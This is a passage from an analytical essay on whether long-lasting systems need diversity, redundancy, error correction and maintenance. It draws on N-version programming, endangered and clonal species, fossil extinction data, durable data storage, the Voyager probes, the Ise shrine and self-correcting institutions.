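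None of this evidence tests survival over ages. The experiments measured how much growth varied, not whether the grassland survived. Researchers also weeded the plots at Cedar Creek and Jena to keep out other species, so we can't tell whether the single-species plots would have lasted without help. The experiments are also far too small. If 200 plots all survived for 20 years, and their risks were independent, the hazard could still be as high as 7% per century, about a thousand times the hazard that gives an even chance of lasting a million years.

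Diversity may well matter more over very long times than over decades. According to *Environmental heterogeneity modulates the effect of plant diversity on the spatial variability*, the insurance effect should be stronger where conditions vary more. Conditions vary much more over a million years than over twenty. But the rarest shocks are also the most likely to hit every species at once, which would make diversity less useful. The effects of biodiversity loss over larger areas and longer times are unclear, according to *Quantifying effects of biodiversity on ecosystem functioning across times and places*.

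### Twenty-seven programs for one job

Software engineers have tried to get different responses by using different designs. In N-version programming, several teams write programs to the same specification without consulting one another, and the programs vote on each answer. The method is most reliable when the programs fail independently.

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program to decide, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Every program had to pass 200 random tests before it ran on a million more. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the tests,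 compared with the 127 expected if failures were independent, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two tests, eight programs failed together.

About half of the faults involved more than one program, and students at different universities made the same mistakes. For example, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give the wrong answer in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Knight and Leveson didn't think the specification had caused the shared mistakes, and suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. In a follow-up, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that small differences in how the teams worked would do little to prevent shared faults.

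In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems that write software. They combined 23 AI models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the first 200 tests. On a million further tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 times expected if they had failed independently. Many programs contained the same geometrical mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they used the circle that passes through all three, which isn't always the smallest circle that contains them.

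Voting still cut failures to about a third. Over the million tests, a single program failed 387 times on average, and a group of three failed 131 times. The worst program failed 10,469 times, and the worst group 419 times. If the programs had failed independently, voting would have cut failures roughly a thousandfold, and the average group would have failed less than once.

Twenty-seven of the 48 programs never failed, so diversity wasn't the only way to avoid failure. A single correct design is as good as a group of different ones if someone can tell which design is correct.

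### Monocultures in fields and on computers

By 1970, about 85% of the maize in the United States had Texas cytoplasm, a trait that stopped plants from producing pollen and so saved seed companies the cost of removing the pollen-bearing tassels by hand. The trait also made the plants highly vulnerable to a new strain of the fungus that causes southern corn leaf blight. The disease destroyed about 15% of the national crop that year, a loss of roughly a billion dollars. Farmers had been growing many different hybrids, but most shared this trait and so responded to the fungus in the same way. Seed companies ended the epidemic by going back to ordinary cytoplasm, which was possible only because they still had some.

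On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows computers running its software. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows computers, but they included many at airlines, banks and hospitals. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within an hour and a half, but many machines had to be repaired by hand. The insurer Parametrix estimated the losses of the largest American companies at $5.4 billion. Apple and Linux computers kept working, and so did Windows computers without CrowdStrike's software.

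Diversity would have limited the damage, but so would updating a few machines first and waiting, because CrowdStrike would have found the fault before updating the rest. Staggering changes can thus protect identical copies, much as Eubanks proposed protecting copies by keeping them in different places. Staggering wouldn't have stopped the blight, because nobody controls when a fungus arrives.

In both cases, the shared flaw made one shock much larger. But maize farming recovered within a couple of years and most of the computers within days, so neither case shows that monocultures can't last.

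### What diversity costs

Writing several versions of a program costs several times as much as writing one, although AI has made writing programs much cheaper. Different designs also have to work together. If each pair of designs needs its own adapter, ten designs need 45 adapters and twenty need 190. A common standard reduces this to one interface per design, but a flaw in the standard can then affect every design.

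The parts of a diverse system can also get in one another's way. In *A General Methodology for Designing Self-Organizing Systems*, Gershenson calls this friction and defines it as one part gaining less than the other parts lose as a result. He proposes adding mediators, just as traffic lights mediate between drivers who want the same stretch of road. But mediators can fail too, as can the systems that manage spares.

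Disagreement between programs can also stop a system. Knight and Leveson report that two different programs controlled the slats and flaps on the wings of the Airbus A310. If their outputs differed by too much, the system disconnected after a set delay. On part of the Swedish railways, a disagreement between two programs turned the signals red. Comparing two programs can show that something is wrong, but not which program is right. These responses were acceptable because the pilots had backup procedures and trains can stop, but they would be dangerous in a system that has to keep running.

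### Whether a changing world needs many kinds of error detector

Takahashi (2026), in *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others*, argues that finding errors depends on diversity. People have limited attention and memory, so they build simplified pictures of the world and can notice an error only if it concerns something in their picture. One person may see a safety risk in a new law, while another sees an injustice. Takahashi concludes that differences in how people think work as a distributed system for detecting errors that no single way of thinking would find. Such a system seems necessary in a changing world, which keeps producing new kinds of error.

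Takahashi offers a theory rather than experimental evidence, and the argument that diversity is necessary has gaps. Takahashi argues convincingly that any one observer will miss some errors, but a system can survive unnoticed errors if they aren't fatal. More observers help only if they miss different errors, just as spare copies help only if they don't all fail together. Observers must also understand one another's warnings, which is why Takahashi wants AI to translate between different ways of seeing without forcing them to agree.

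Toom's memory, where every cell follows the same rule, shows that identical detectors can be enough when the errors are always of the same kind. The case for diversity is stronger when new kinds of error keep appearing, but even a diverse set of detectors will eventually be out of date if it is fixed. The system then needs to produce new detectors before an error that the old ones miss destroys it. It can do this by keeping many kinds at once or by redesigning a single kind quickly enough.

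## Long-lived species and clones with little diversity

Biologists have sequenced the genomes of several wild populations that lasted for thousands of years with hardly any genetic diversity. These populations had few different kinds of individual to fall back on and little variation from which to produce new ones. If diversity were necessary for lasting, they should not have survived that long.

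### Small populations that lasted

How fast a population loses genetic diversity depends on its effective size, meaning the size of an idealised population that would lose diversity at the same rate. *Seven reasons why threatened species managers must consider genetic health* (Bail, Hoskin and colleagues, 2026) puts effective size at about a tenth of the headcount on average.

The vaquita is a porpoise that lives only in the northern Gulf of California. About 600 were alive in 1997, and about ten were left when Robinson, Kyriazis and colleagues analysed 20 vaquita genomes in *The critically endangered vaquita is not doomed to extinction by inbreeding depression* (2022). The two copies of the genome inside each animal differ at only about one site in 11,000, among the lowest figures for any species. In the history that best fits the data, the effective population size fell from 4,485 to 2,807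 about 26,000 years ago, although that date is very uncertain. The recent collapse happened because vaquitas drown in fishing nets.

Being rare for a long time may even have helped the vaquita. Large populations carry many harmful recessive mutations, which do damage only when an animal inherits two copies. In a small population this happens often, so selection removes the worst of these mutations. In simulations that started with ten vaquitas and cut deaths in nets by 90%, the species died out within 50 years in 27% of runs. With a past population 20 times larger, it died out in 52%. But the simulations left out disease and the ability to adapt, which are the main reasons to think a species needs diversity.

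Foxes have lived on California's Channel Islands for over 9,000 years. Robinson, Ortega-Del Vecchyo and colleagues (2016), in *Genomic Flatlining in the Endangered Island Fox*, estimated effective population sizes of 133 on San Miguel and 64 on San Nicolas for most of the last 500 generations. In a San Nicolas fox, the two copies of the genome differ at about one site in 70,000, compared with one in 830 in a mainland grey fox. The team attributed this uniformity to a population crash in the 1970s, but Robinson, Brown and colleagues (2018), in *Purging of Strongly Deleterious Mutations Explains Long-Term Persistence*, found that a fox from 1929 was just as uniform.

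The foxes still seem healthy. Only seven of 119 island foxes had an inborn skeletal defect, about the same share as on the mainland, whereas 58% of the inbred wolves on Isle Royale in Michigan had abnormal vertebrae. Island foxes do carry slightly more harmful mutations than mainland foxes, and the 2016 study found no sign that small populations had been better at removing them. The 2018 study's simulations suggest that island populations accumulate mildly harmful mutations but have 68% fewer of the most harmful recessive ones. In the 1990s, golden eagles and disease reduced four of the six island populations by more than 90%, but all four recovered quickly with human help.

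The last woolly mammoths lived on Wrangel Island, which rising seas cut off from Siberia about 10,000 years ago. *Last surviving woolly mammoths were inbred but not doomed to extinction* (2024) analyzes 21 mammoth genomes, 14 of them from the island. The island population started with at most eight animals, grew to 200 or 300 within 20 generations and lasted 6,000 years. Mildly harmful mutations built up all that time, while selection slowly removed the most harmful mutations.

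Earlier work had pointed to genetic decline. Rogers and Slatkin (2017), in *Excess of genomic defects in a woolly mammoth on Wrangel island*, found more damaged genes in a late island mammoth than in an older one from the mainland. *Functional Architecture of Deleterious Genetic Variants* suggests that such damage may have contributed to the extinction. Love Dalén, the senior author of the 2024 study, rejects the view that the mammoths were bound to die out because of their genes, and suspects that a random event killed them.

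Both could be partly right. The island mammoths had lost diversity in an important group of immune genes, so a new disease would have been a random event that they were badly equipped to survive. Stockholm University's *New genetic study reveals the woolly mammoths' journey towards extinction* reports that they were inbred for hundreds of generations. None of the genomes come from the last 300 years before the extinction. There were no mammoths anywhere else by then, so a single local disaster could end the species.

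These populations show that diversity isn't necessary for lasting several thousand years, but they are little evidence about lasting a million, because many populations would last as long as these by luck even with a 1% chance of dying out each century. Luck is a much worse explanation for the survival of Hector's and Māui dolphins in New Zealand, which have had small effective populations for about 700,000 years according to *Leveraging Synteny to Generate Reference Genomes for Conservation*. But that figure comes from reconstructing past population sizes from present genomes, and van Oosterhout, Speak and colleagues (2026) warn in *Genomic erosion in the assessment of species' extinction risk and recovery potential* that such reconstructions can be unreliable.

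### Evidence that low diversity is dangerous

Bail and colleagues argue that low diversity and inbreeding substantially raise the risk of extinction. They cite a comparison in which 170 threatened species had, on average, 35% less genetic diversity than related species that weren't threatened. Shaw, Farquharson and colleagues' meta-analysis of 628 species, *Global meta-analysis shows action is needed to halt genetic diversity loss* (2025), found that populations are losing genetic diversity.

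Neither result shows that losing diversity causes extinction, because a species whose population is shrinking for some other reason also loses diversity. The link between low diversity and threatened status is also weaker in some newer data. *The Vertebrate Genomes Project Phase I* found only a weak correlation between genetic diversity and conservation status across 579 vertebrate species, and *Quaternary Habitat Fluctuations and Demographic Dynamics in Turtles* found no significant correlation. Biologists once linked the high death rate of cheetah cubs to the species' lack of genetic variation, but Anwar, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Inbreeding Depression in Wild Mammals*, cite a later field study in which predators caused 73% of cub deaths.

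Direct comparisons are better evidence. Bail and colleagues describe inbred and non-inbred populations of the Glanville fritillary butterfly that were reintroduced. Two-thirds of the non-inbred populations survived their first winter, and none of the inbred ones did. This comparison is like the removal experiments that Frank's argument calls into question. It shows that suddenly losing diversity harms a species used to having it, but not that a species that has had little diversity for thousands of years is in the same danger.

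Van Oosterhout and colleagues' simulations support this distinction and show its limits. After a crash to an effective size of ten, populations that had once been large died out more often than populations that had always been small, because their greater diversity included more hidden harmful mutations. But that diversity also made them better able to adapt when the environment changed.

Being small for a long time doesn't reliably remove the danger of inbreeding for a population either. The Devils Hole pupfish has been isolated and few in number for thousands of generations. In *Long-term small effective population size, inbreeding, and a recessive lethal haplotype*, Tian, Alexandre and colleagues (2026) still found a strong association between inbreeding and embryo death in the species.

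### Clones and parasites

Parasites threaten uniform populations, as the maize blight of 1970 showed. In 2021 Gibson and Nguyen combined 102 studies and found that in experiments, genetic diversity reduced parasitism by about half in crops and about a fifth in other hosts. They found no consistent relationship in natural populations.

The Amazon molly is a natural test of whether a species needs diversity to last. This all-female fish descends from a cross between two species about 100,000 years ago, and its daughters are clones of their mothers. For *Differences in Parasite Infection Status and Behavior* (2026), Sheehy, Aguiñaga and colleagues caught 69 Amazon mollies and 59 sailfin mollies, one of the two parent species, at two sites in Texas and counted the parasites in their gills. At one site, the clones were more likely to have parasites. At the other, most fish of both species had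 parasites, and the infection rates did not differ significantly. Infected clones had no more parasites than infected sailfins at either site.

Even the difference at the first site may have nothing to do with genes. After a simulated predator attack, the clones were more likely to venture into the open, so they may encounter more parasites. Amazon mollies also have some genetic diversity within each fish, which inherited different versions of many genes from the two parent species. This may help her immune system, but it doesn't make her respond differently from her sisters. She also needs sperm from a related species to start her eggs developing, although the sperm contributes no genes, so her species can't outlast its sexual relatives, however well it copes with parasites.

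Asexual mites don't have this problem, and some of their lineages may be tens of millions of years old. Maraun, Bischof and colleagues (2022), in *"Jack‐of‐all‐trades" is parthenogenetic*, compared 475 sexual species of oribatid mite with 181 that reproduce without males. The asexual species had an average range of 43 million square kilometres, compared with 23 million for the sexual species. They infer that the asexual mites are generalists, each with a genotype that tolerates a wide variety of conditions.

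The evidence for this is only suggestive. Related species tend to reproduce in the same way, so analyses need to account for relatedness. Of two that did, one found a link that chance would produce about 4% of the time, and the other found no significant difference. A species can also be widespread and still be a specialist, like the mites that live all over the world but almost only on coasts. *Oppiella nova*, the asexual mite whose age is important to the argument that species can last without sex, is on Maraun and colleagues' list of species that may be both widespread and rather young.

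If this is right, though, the mites have a substitute for diversity, because one flexible genotype can produce the variety of responses that Ashby's law requires. Specialist clones may have arisen just as often as flexible ones and died out when the conditions they depended on disappeared.

### Old groups and wide ranges

Fossils cover much longer periods. The survivorship curves Van Valen published in 1973 were nearly straight, which means that a group's chance of going extinct in a given period stays roughly the same as it ages. He proposed that a species' competitors, predators and parasites keep evolving too, so it has to keep adapting just to maintain its chances of survival. He called this the Red Queen hypothesis, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place.

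A constant risk of extinction counts against the idea that lineages gradually build up diversity or anything else they need to last. It is also surprising, because a group's average risk should fall with age even if no lineage gets safer, as the riskier ones die out first. If half the genera in a group have a 10% risk of extinction per million years and half have a 2% risk, the average starts at 6% but falls to about 2.6% after 30 million years, when most of the riskier genera are gone. Van Valen's curves therefore suggest that risks didn't differ much within the groups he plotted. Later work found more of a decline. In 2008 Finnegan, Payne and Wang reported that young genera of marine animals had often been more likely to die out than old ones.

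Geographic range is one trait that does predict survival. Payne and Finnegan showed in 2007 that widespread genera of marine invertebrates survived better through most of the last 500 million years, even after allowing for how many species they contained and how common they were. The advantage was smaller in mass extinctions. Some of the advantage may also not be real, because widespread animals leave fossils in more places, which makes their earliest and latest members easier to find.

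In 1986, the palaeontologist David Jablonski used fossil molluscs from the coasts of North America to separate the effect of geographic range on survival from the effect of diversity. In ordinary times, genera with many species survived better than genera with few. In the mass extinction that killed the dinosaurs, genera spread over a wide area still did better, but the number of species made no difference, because many species in one sea could all die together.

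I would count a wide geographic range mainly as redundancy, with distance making failures more independent. A clone living on five continents has no diversity, but a drought on one continent does not harm the populations on the other four. A wide range can also be a sign of diversity, because a widespread species may consist of many local types, as Maraun and colleagues point out. It can be a sign of neither if the species is widespread because each individual is hardy. Premise 4 therefore needs an exception for identical spares that are far enough apart, but this exception does not cover global shocks.

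### One biosphere

The biosphere, meaning all life on Earth, is the oldest known complex system. It has lasted about 3.5 billion years, even though the Sun has become much brighter in that time. It has enormous diversity and redundancy, but it is a single case.

In 2020 the Earth scientist Toby Tyrrell used simulations to test whether Earth stayed habitable because of stabilising mechanisms or by luck. He gave each of 100,000 simulated planets random feedbacks that pushed its temperature up or down, then ran each planet 100 times for three billion years with random disturbances. If only luck mattered, every planet would have had the same chance of staying habitable, whereas if only mechanisms mattered, each planet would have either always succeeded or always failed. About 9% of the planets stayed habitable in at least one run, and nearly all of those failed in more than half of their runs.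 Good feedbacks made success more likely, but a planet usually needed luck as well. Tyrrell chose the feedbacks at random instead of deriving them from chemistry or biology, so the percentages are weak evidence about real planets.

In 1981 the biologist W. Ford Doolittle objected to the Gaia hypothesis, which holds that life helps to keep Earth habitable. He argued that the feedbacks this requires look like products of natural selection, but that biospheres don't compete or have offspring. He later argued that selection can work through survival alone. If biospheres differ in how well they last, the more durable ones become more common among the survivors and have more time to acquire other features that help them last.

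Tim Lenton and colleagues have proposed a version that needs only one planet. Life and its environment settle into an arrangement. If it is unstable, it soon collapses and another replaces it. Suppose unstable arrangements last a million years on average and stable ones last 100 million. Even if only one new arrangement in 20 is stable, the planet spends 84% of its time in stable ones. This works only if some life survives every collapse.

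Selection by persistence makes an old biosphere more likely to be sturdy, but how much more likely depends on how common sturdy biospheres were at the start. Suppose one biosphere in 100 starts with a 2% risk of ending per 100 million years, and the rest have a 20% risk. After 3.5 billion years, 92% of the survivors are the sturdy kind. If only one in 100,000 starts out sturdy, about 1% of the survivors are sturdy, and the rest are fragile ones that lasted by chance. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth, so we can't conclude from Earth's age alone that its biosphere is sturdy, let alone that diversity made it sturdy.

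In 2008 Chivian and colleagues reported that water 2.8 kilometres down a South African gold mine contained almost nothing but one species of bacterium, *Desulforudis audaxviator*, which lives on chemicals from the surrounding rock. In 2021 Becraft and colleagues compared its genomes from three continents and found them more than 99% identical. They concluded that it had barely changed since the continents separated, between 55 and 165 million years ago. If the bacterium didn't spread between continents more recently, it is a better counterexample to the need for diversity than the foxes or porpoises, although it lives in a place where very little changes.

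## Upkeep, durable materials and lasting without repair

According to premise 5, spares and correctors are physical too, so they need maintenance. Yet scholars can still read Mesopotamian clay tablets that lay in the ground for 4,000 years without maintenance. Whether a record can last a million or a billion years without maintenance depends on how much energy it takes to change it.

### How high an energy barrier has to be

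Suppose a tiny magnet stores one bit by pointing up or down. To flip, it has to pass through positions of higher energy, much as a ball has to go over a hill to reach the next valley. Physicists call the extra energy a barrier, *E*. Heat jostles the magnet all the time, and occasionally a jolt is strong enough to push it over. The average wait is

t₀ exp(E/kT),

where t₀ is about a nanosecond for a small magnet, *T* is the temperature above absolute zero, and *k* is a constant that converts temperature into energy. An ordinary jolt has an energy of roughly kT, so E/kT compares the barrier with the jolts.

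A bit lasts ten years on average if the energy barrier to flipping is about 40 kT, and a billion years if it is about 59 kT. Making the barrier about 50% higher therefore makes the bit last about 100 million times as long. A large archive needs a higher barrier because it has more bits that could flip. A petabyte is 8 × 10^15 bits, and the barrier has to be about 100 kT for a 99% chance that none of them flips in a billion years.

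An archive that can tolerate a few errors needs a lower energy barrier. In *Towards Gigayear Storage Using a Silicon-Nitride/Tungsten Based Medium*, de Vries, Schellenberg and colleagues (2013) calculated that, if one bit in 100,000 may be wrong, a barrier of 63 kT is enough for a million years and 70 kT for a billion. Ordinary error-correcting codes can correct that many errors once, when someone reads the archive, so it needs redundancy but no maintenance before then. Premise 5 therefore fails for stored information if heat is the only threat.

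The result is very sensitive to temperature. A bit that would last a billion years at 27 °C would last only about 5 million at 57 °C. A barrier against heat also doesn't protect against much larger jolts, such as a particle from a decaying uranium atom, which carries over a million times as much energy as a 100 kT barrier. De Vries and colleagues point out that the calculation doesn't cover theft or meteorites either. They still prefer a durable material to a carefully controlled vault, because they doubt that anyone would maintain a vault for a million years.

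### Whether a barrier is redundancy by another name

The energy barrier that protects a magnetic bit is roughly proportional to the size of the grain that stores it, according to *Magnetic storage device with improved temporal stability*. If each atom contributed 0.01 kT, for example, a bit would need 5,900 atoms to last a billion years. Its expected life would grow exponentially with the number of atoms, much as a document's does with the number of independent copies. When one atom's magnetism turns the wrong way, its neighbours pull it back, somewhat like a majority vote.

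The grain's extra atoms count as redundancy as defined here, because fewer would be enough if heat never disturbed them. It is harder to call this error correction, because no separate step detects an error. The forces that pull a disturbed atom back are the same ones that make the grain a magnet, and if that counted as correction, the stiffness of granite would too.

Even a single chemical bond can provide a high enough barrier. Breaking a bond between two carbon atoms takes about 140 kT at room temperature, which is more than the petabyte archive needs, so in principle one bond could hold a bit for a billion years without any redundancy. But bonds often break much sooner because water or oxygen reacts with them, and these reactions have a lower barrier, so keeping water out can matter as much as choosing a strong material.

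### Records in tungsten, glass and DNA

De Vries and colleagues made a test sample from tungsten lines about 100 nanometres wide, sealed in silicon nitride, a hard ceramic. They heated it to speed up ageing. By their formula, a sample that has at most one error in a million bits after an hour at 172 °C should last a million years at 27 °C. The lines showed no visible damage after an hour at 200 °C, or after a test at 575 °C. Four hours at 1,100 °C, a temperature that can occur in a house fire, destroyed them.

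This is encouraging but weak evidence. The team looked at lines under a microscope and did not count errors in millions of bits. The formula also assumes that a bit fails in a single jump over one barrier, but many materials change in a series of smaller steps. The formula does not cover what happened to another sample, which held barcodes. Heat cracked its ceramic top layer, and simple software could no longer read many of the codes, although the tungsten underneath was still there. Better software or a better microscope might have read them, so how long a record lasts depends partly on the tools used to read it.

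Glass may last even longer. In 2014 Zhang, Gecevičius and colleagues at the University of Southampton used a laser to write data as tiny structures inside quartz glass. They extrapolated from heating tests that the data would last about 3 × 10^20 years at 30 °C, some 20 billion times the age of the universe. Something else will break the glass before then, but the result suggests that heat won't erase the data.

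DNA is much less stable. In 2012 Allentoft and colleagues studied the bones of moa, extinct birds from New Zealand, and estimated that at about 13 °C, half of the DNA stretches 242 letters long break within 521 years. To make DNA last longer, Grass and colleagues in 2015 encoded 83 kilobytes of text in nearly 5,000 short pieces of DNA, added an error-correcting code and sealed the DNA in silica, which keeps water out. After a week at 70 °C, which they considered equivalent to about 2,000 years in central Europe, they recovered the text without errors. They estimated that the text could last over a million years at −18 °C.

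Cold ground can preserve DNA for a similar time without any design. In 2022, Kjær and colleagues reported DNA about two million years old from northern Greenland, the oldest recovered by then. It came from more than a hundred kinds of plants and animals. Only short fragments survived, which were enough to identify a mastodon but far from enough to recreate the animal.

### Dormant life

Seeds and spores preserve a pattern together with the machinery to start it up again. Date palm seeds about 2,000 years old, found at the fortress of Masada in Israel, have grown into trees. In 2021 Shmakova and colleagues revived a bdelloid rotifer from Siberian permafrost about 24,000 years old, and it reproduced. Researchers have also claimed much older revivals, including bacteria from a salt crystal 250 million years old, but critics suspect that modern bacteria contaminated the samples.

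A fully dormant cell can't repair its DNA, so damage builds up until the cell wakes. If the damage is too great to repair by then, the cell dies. A cell that stays slightly active can keep repairing its DNA, but it needs a little energy all the time. Johnson, Hebsgaard and colleagues compared these two strategies in 2007 using bacteria in permafrost. In samples up to about half a million years old, they found living bacteria with signs of slow metabolism and DNA repair. They concluded that over such long periods, repair works better than dormancy.

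This supports premise 5 for bacteria, but only over long periods, since dormancy is clearly enough for thousands of years. The need for repair also depends on the material. DNA decays fast enough for slow repair to be worth the energy, while data in quartz glass may not need repair for as long as the Earth exists.

### A machine that nobody can reach

Glass discs and dormant seeds store a pattern but don't run a process. High barriers to change can't protect all of a running machine, because some of its states have to keep changing. The machine also uses energy, and its moving parts wear out.

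The two Voyager space probes, launched in 1977, show how long a machine can last when nobody can replace its parts. In 2004, two heaters on Voyager 1 lost power and its main roll thrusters stopped working. The probe used its backup set for about two decades until engineers got the main ones working again, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *NASA Engineers Revive Long-Dormant Thrusters on Voyager 1*. In November 2023, a memory chip failed and the probe stopped sending readable data. Engineers couldn't repair the chip, so they divided the code it had held into sections and stored them elsewhere in the memory, according to *NASA's Voyager 1 Resumes Sending Engineering Updates to Earth* (2024) from JPL, the NASA laboratory that runs the mission.

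Some of the probe's corrections are automatic. In October 2026, Voyager 1 was out of contact for 48 hours, then resumed contact before the team had sent any commands to fix the problem. JPL's *NASA’s Voyager 1 Conserves Power, Resolves Brief Communications Pause* (2026) reports that one group of thrusters had gone offline and the probe's computers had switched on the backups, as they are programmed to do when they detect a problem.

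Voyager 1's data stopped again on 14 November 2026. *Voyager 1 Communication Fails Right as It Hits a Full Light-Day* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the spacecraft is still sending a plain radio signal without measurements, and that NASA was still looking for the cause on 27 November. Each repair attempt is slow because a command takes 24 hours to arrive and the reply takes another 24.

Even if engineers solve this problem, the probes will run out of power. NASA says each probe loses about 4 watts a year as its plutonium decays. Engineers have turned off most of the instruments, and in 2026 they replaced three devices on each probe with others already on board that use less power. Voyager therefore has redundancy and error correction, directed by skilled people on Earth. It has almost no maintenance in the sense used here, because the engineers can only make better use of what is already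 on board.

Each probe also carries the Golden Record, a gold-plated copper disc of sounds and images from Earth. NASA expects it to last more than a billion years, according to the Associated Press' *NASA's Voyager 1 phones home from an awe-inspiring one light-day away*. If so, the disc will last at least ten million times as long as the probe keeps working, although both travel through the same empty space.

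Some processes run for a very long time without upkeep. About two billion years ago, uranium deposits at Oklo in Gabon became natural nuclear reactors. Groundwater kept the reaction going, and when the rock got too hot, the water boiled away and the reaction stopped until the rock had cooled. This went on for hundreds of thousands of years. But Oklo had few kinds of parts and would have worked just as well with them rearranged, so it hardly counts as complex and doesn't show that complex systems can last without maintenance.

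### A shrine that is always new

Carpenters at Ise in Japan have rebuilt the main shrine buildings about every twenty years since 690, most recently in 2013. The buildings have thatched roofs and wooden posts set straight into the ground, so they would rot without upkeep. The carpenters put up each new building on an empty plot next to the old one while it is still standing, so they can copy it directly. Older carpenters can also teach the younger ones who will lead the next rebuilding.

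Civil wars stopped the rebuilding for more than 120 years in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries. When it resumed, nobody alive had seen it done, so the builders relied on records and related skills. Historians think some details of the design changed. Whether the shrine persisted through this gap depends on whether those details matter. A pattern can evidently survive a long break in maintenance if enough of it exists elsewhere, such as in documents.

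The temple of Hōryū-ji, near Nara, is about as old as the shrine at Ise and still contains much of its original timber. Its posts stand on stones, which keeps them drier, and carpenters have repaired it from time to time instead of replacing it. A wooden building can therefore last 1,300 years without frequent rebuilding. Sturdier construction has made major repairs rarer at Hōryū-ji, but the temple still needs them.

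### Who repairs the repairers

Carpenters grow old and repair machines break down, so repairers seem to need repairers of their own, in the same endless chain that Downer described for systems that manage spares. *The Error Correction Recursion Problem* (2026), an essay about machines that copy themselves, argues that the chain can end if errors are rare enough at the start.

The argument works well for data. Suppose engineers build error correction in layers, each made from the parts below it, and each layer turns an error rate *p* into 100p². An initial rate of 0.1% falls to 0.01% after one layer, one in a million after two and one in ten billion after three, but an initial rate of 2% rises to 4% and then 16%. The layers reduce errors only if the initial rate is below 1%, and then a few are enough for most purposes, even though every layer is imperfect.

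Wear can push the error rate of a system's parts past the limit above which extra layers of error correction make things worse. If the rate starts at 0.1% and doubles every ten years, it passes a limit of 1% after 33 years. Error correction can't replace maintenance in such a machine, because it works only while the parts are kept in good condition.

The repairers can also repair one another, which turns the chain into a loop. For example, machines in a workshop could build one another's replacements. If each machine builds 1.1 working replacements on average before it wears out, the workshop can keep going as long as it has materials and energy. If the average is only 0.9, about 1% of the machines are left after 44 generations. The loop also has to include every essential part. A workshop that can make everything except one type of bearing will stop when it runs out of those bearings.

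Living cells form such a loop, since their enzymes help to make new enzymes, but simulated organisms often don't. *Requirements for Open-Ended Evolution in Natural and Artificial Systems* notes that von Neumann's self-reproducing automata can't repair themselves and are easily disrupted by their neighbours. Tierra and Avida, two later programs in which digital organisms evolve, solved the problem of disruption by preventing organisms from overwriting one another's memory. Those organisms can last without maintaining themselves only because people maintain the computers they run on.

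Some materials avoid the loop by containing their own repair supplies. *The Error Correction Recursion Problem* describes a plastic with tiny capsules of a healing agent inside it. When a crack breaks the capsules open, the agent fills the crack and hardens, restoring up to 75% of the material's original toughness. This requires no repairer, but each capsule works only once.

### Correcting plans and correcting parts

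A machine that builds copies of itself has to give each copy a plan and a set of physical parts. The plan is digital, so the machine can compare several copies of it and restore the original exactly. But a part's length or angle can be slightly wrong in any direction, and can drift too slowly for anyone to notice.

Suppose a machine's ruler is 1% too long, and the machine uses it to make the ruler for its offspring. The offspring's parts will all be 1% too large, but will look correct when measured with that ruler. If every generation adds another 1%, parts are twice the intended size after 70 generations. If the errors are random, some cancel out, but they still typically add up to about 10% after 100 generations. A majority vote among rulers won't help if they are all copies of the same bad one.

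The essay's solution is to check instruments against something in nature that doesn't drift, such as the spacing of atoms in a crystal or the wavelength of light that a particular atom gives off. The instrument that measures the wavelength may still be slightly wrong, but errors no longer accumulate, because each generation of instruments can start afresh instead of inheriting the errors of the previous one. This is an exception to premise 3, because the correction needs a reference that doesn't have to be a spare copy.

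The essay also estimates how accurate such a machine would have to be. It assumes a probe with 10,000 components and 100 specifications for each, or a million in all, and applies Eigen's formula for the longest genome that a lineage can maintain. With two offspring per probe, the error rate would have to stay below about 0.7 per million specifications in each generation. This limit is probably too strict, because Eigen's formula applies to errors that offspring inherit. A probe with a badly made gear can still make a good one for its offspring if its plans are correct and its instruments are accurate.

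## States, firms and institutions

Governments, churches and companies replace all their people within a few decades. Like the shrine at Ise, they last as patterns that each generation copies from the one before. Elections, courts, audits and a free press provide error correction by exposing mistakes and helping people reverse them. Overlapping agencies and full granaries provide redundancy. Rival centres of power, different crops and different beliefs provide diversity if they respond differently to the same trouble. Maintenance includes repairing roads and training new officials.

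### Arguments for self-correcting societies

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper asked how to organise institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers can't do too much damage. He thought people had spent too long asking who should rule, since no choice of ruler is sure to be a good one. He valued elections because they let people remove a government without bloodshed, even if voters often choose badly. He also preferred small reforms, because their effects are easier to see and they are easier to undo.

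In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch builds on Popper to argue that a society that suppresses criticism will eventually meet a problem it can't solve in time. New problems keep arriving, and solving them takes new knowledge, which people gain by guessing and criticising one another's guesses. But Deutsch also thinks that most past societies stayed the same for many generations because they suppressed new ideas, while open periods like that of classical Athens were short. The argument includes no estimate of how long it takes for an unsolvable problem to arrive, and it could be thousands of years.

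In *Nexus* (2024), the historian Yuval Noah Harari compares institutions by how readily they find and admit their own errors. Scientists can make a career of showing that earlier work was wrong, whereas the Catholic Church has found it hard to admit errors in its teaching. Harari thinks democracies depend on such self-correction, but that constant criticism can also weaken social order.

Popper, Deutsch and Harari use "error correction" to include changing the policy itself, as when voters decide that an old policy was a mistake, whereas the cells in Toom's memory only restore a fixed value. An inquisition is more like Toom's rule, since it detects departures from a doctrine and reverses them. Open and repressive societies can therefore both correct errors, but a body that only restores its doctrine cannot adapt, just as a lineage that copies its genes perfectly cannot.

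### Overlapping agencies and many centres of decision

In 1969 the political scientist Martin Landau applied von Neumann's work on unreliable parts to government. He argued that overlap can make a government more reliable than any of its agencies, and that the American constitution contains a great deal of it. He was replying to reformers who wanted to abolish duplication as waste.

Like other backups, though, agencies can fail together. In 2002, American intelligence agencies agreed that Iraq had biological weapons. An official commission later found that their claims about mobile weapons laboratories rested almost entirely on one informant, who had lied. Adding more agencies that trusted the same informant would not have corrected the error.

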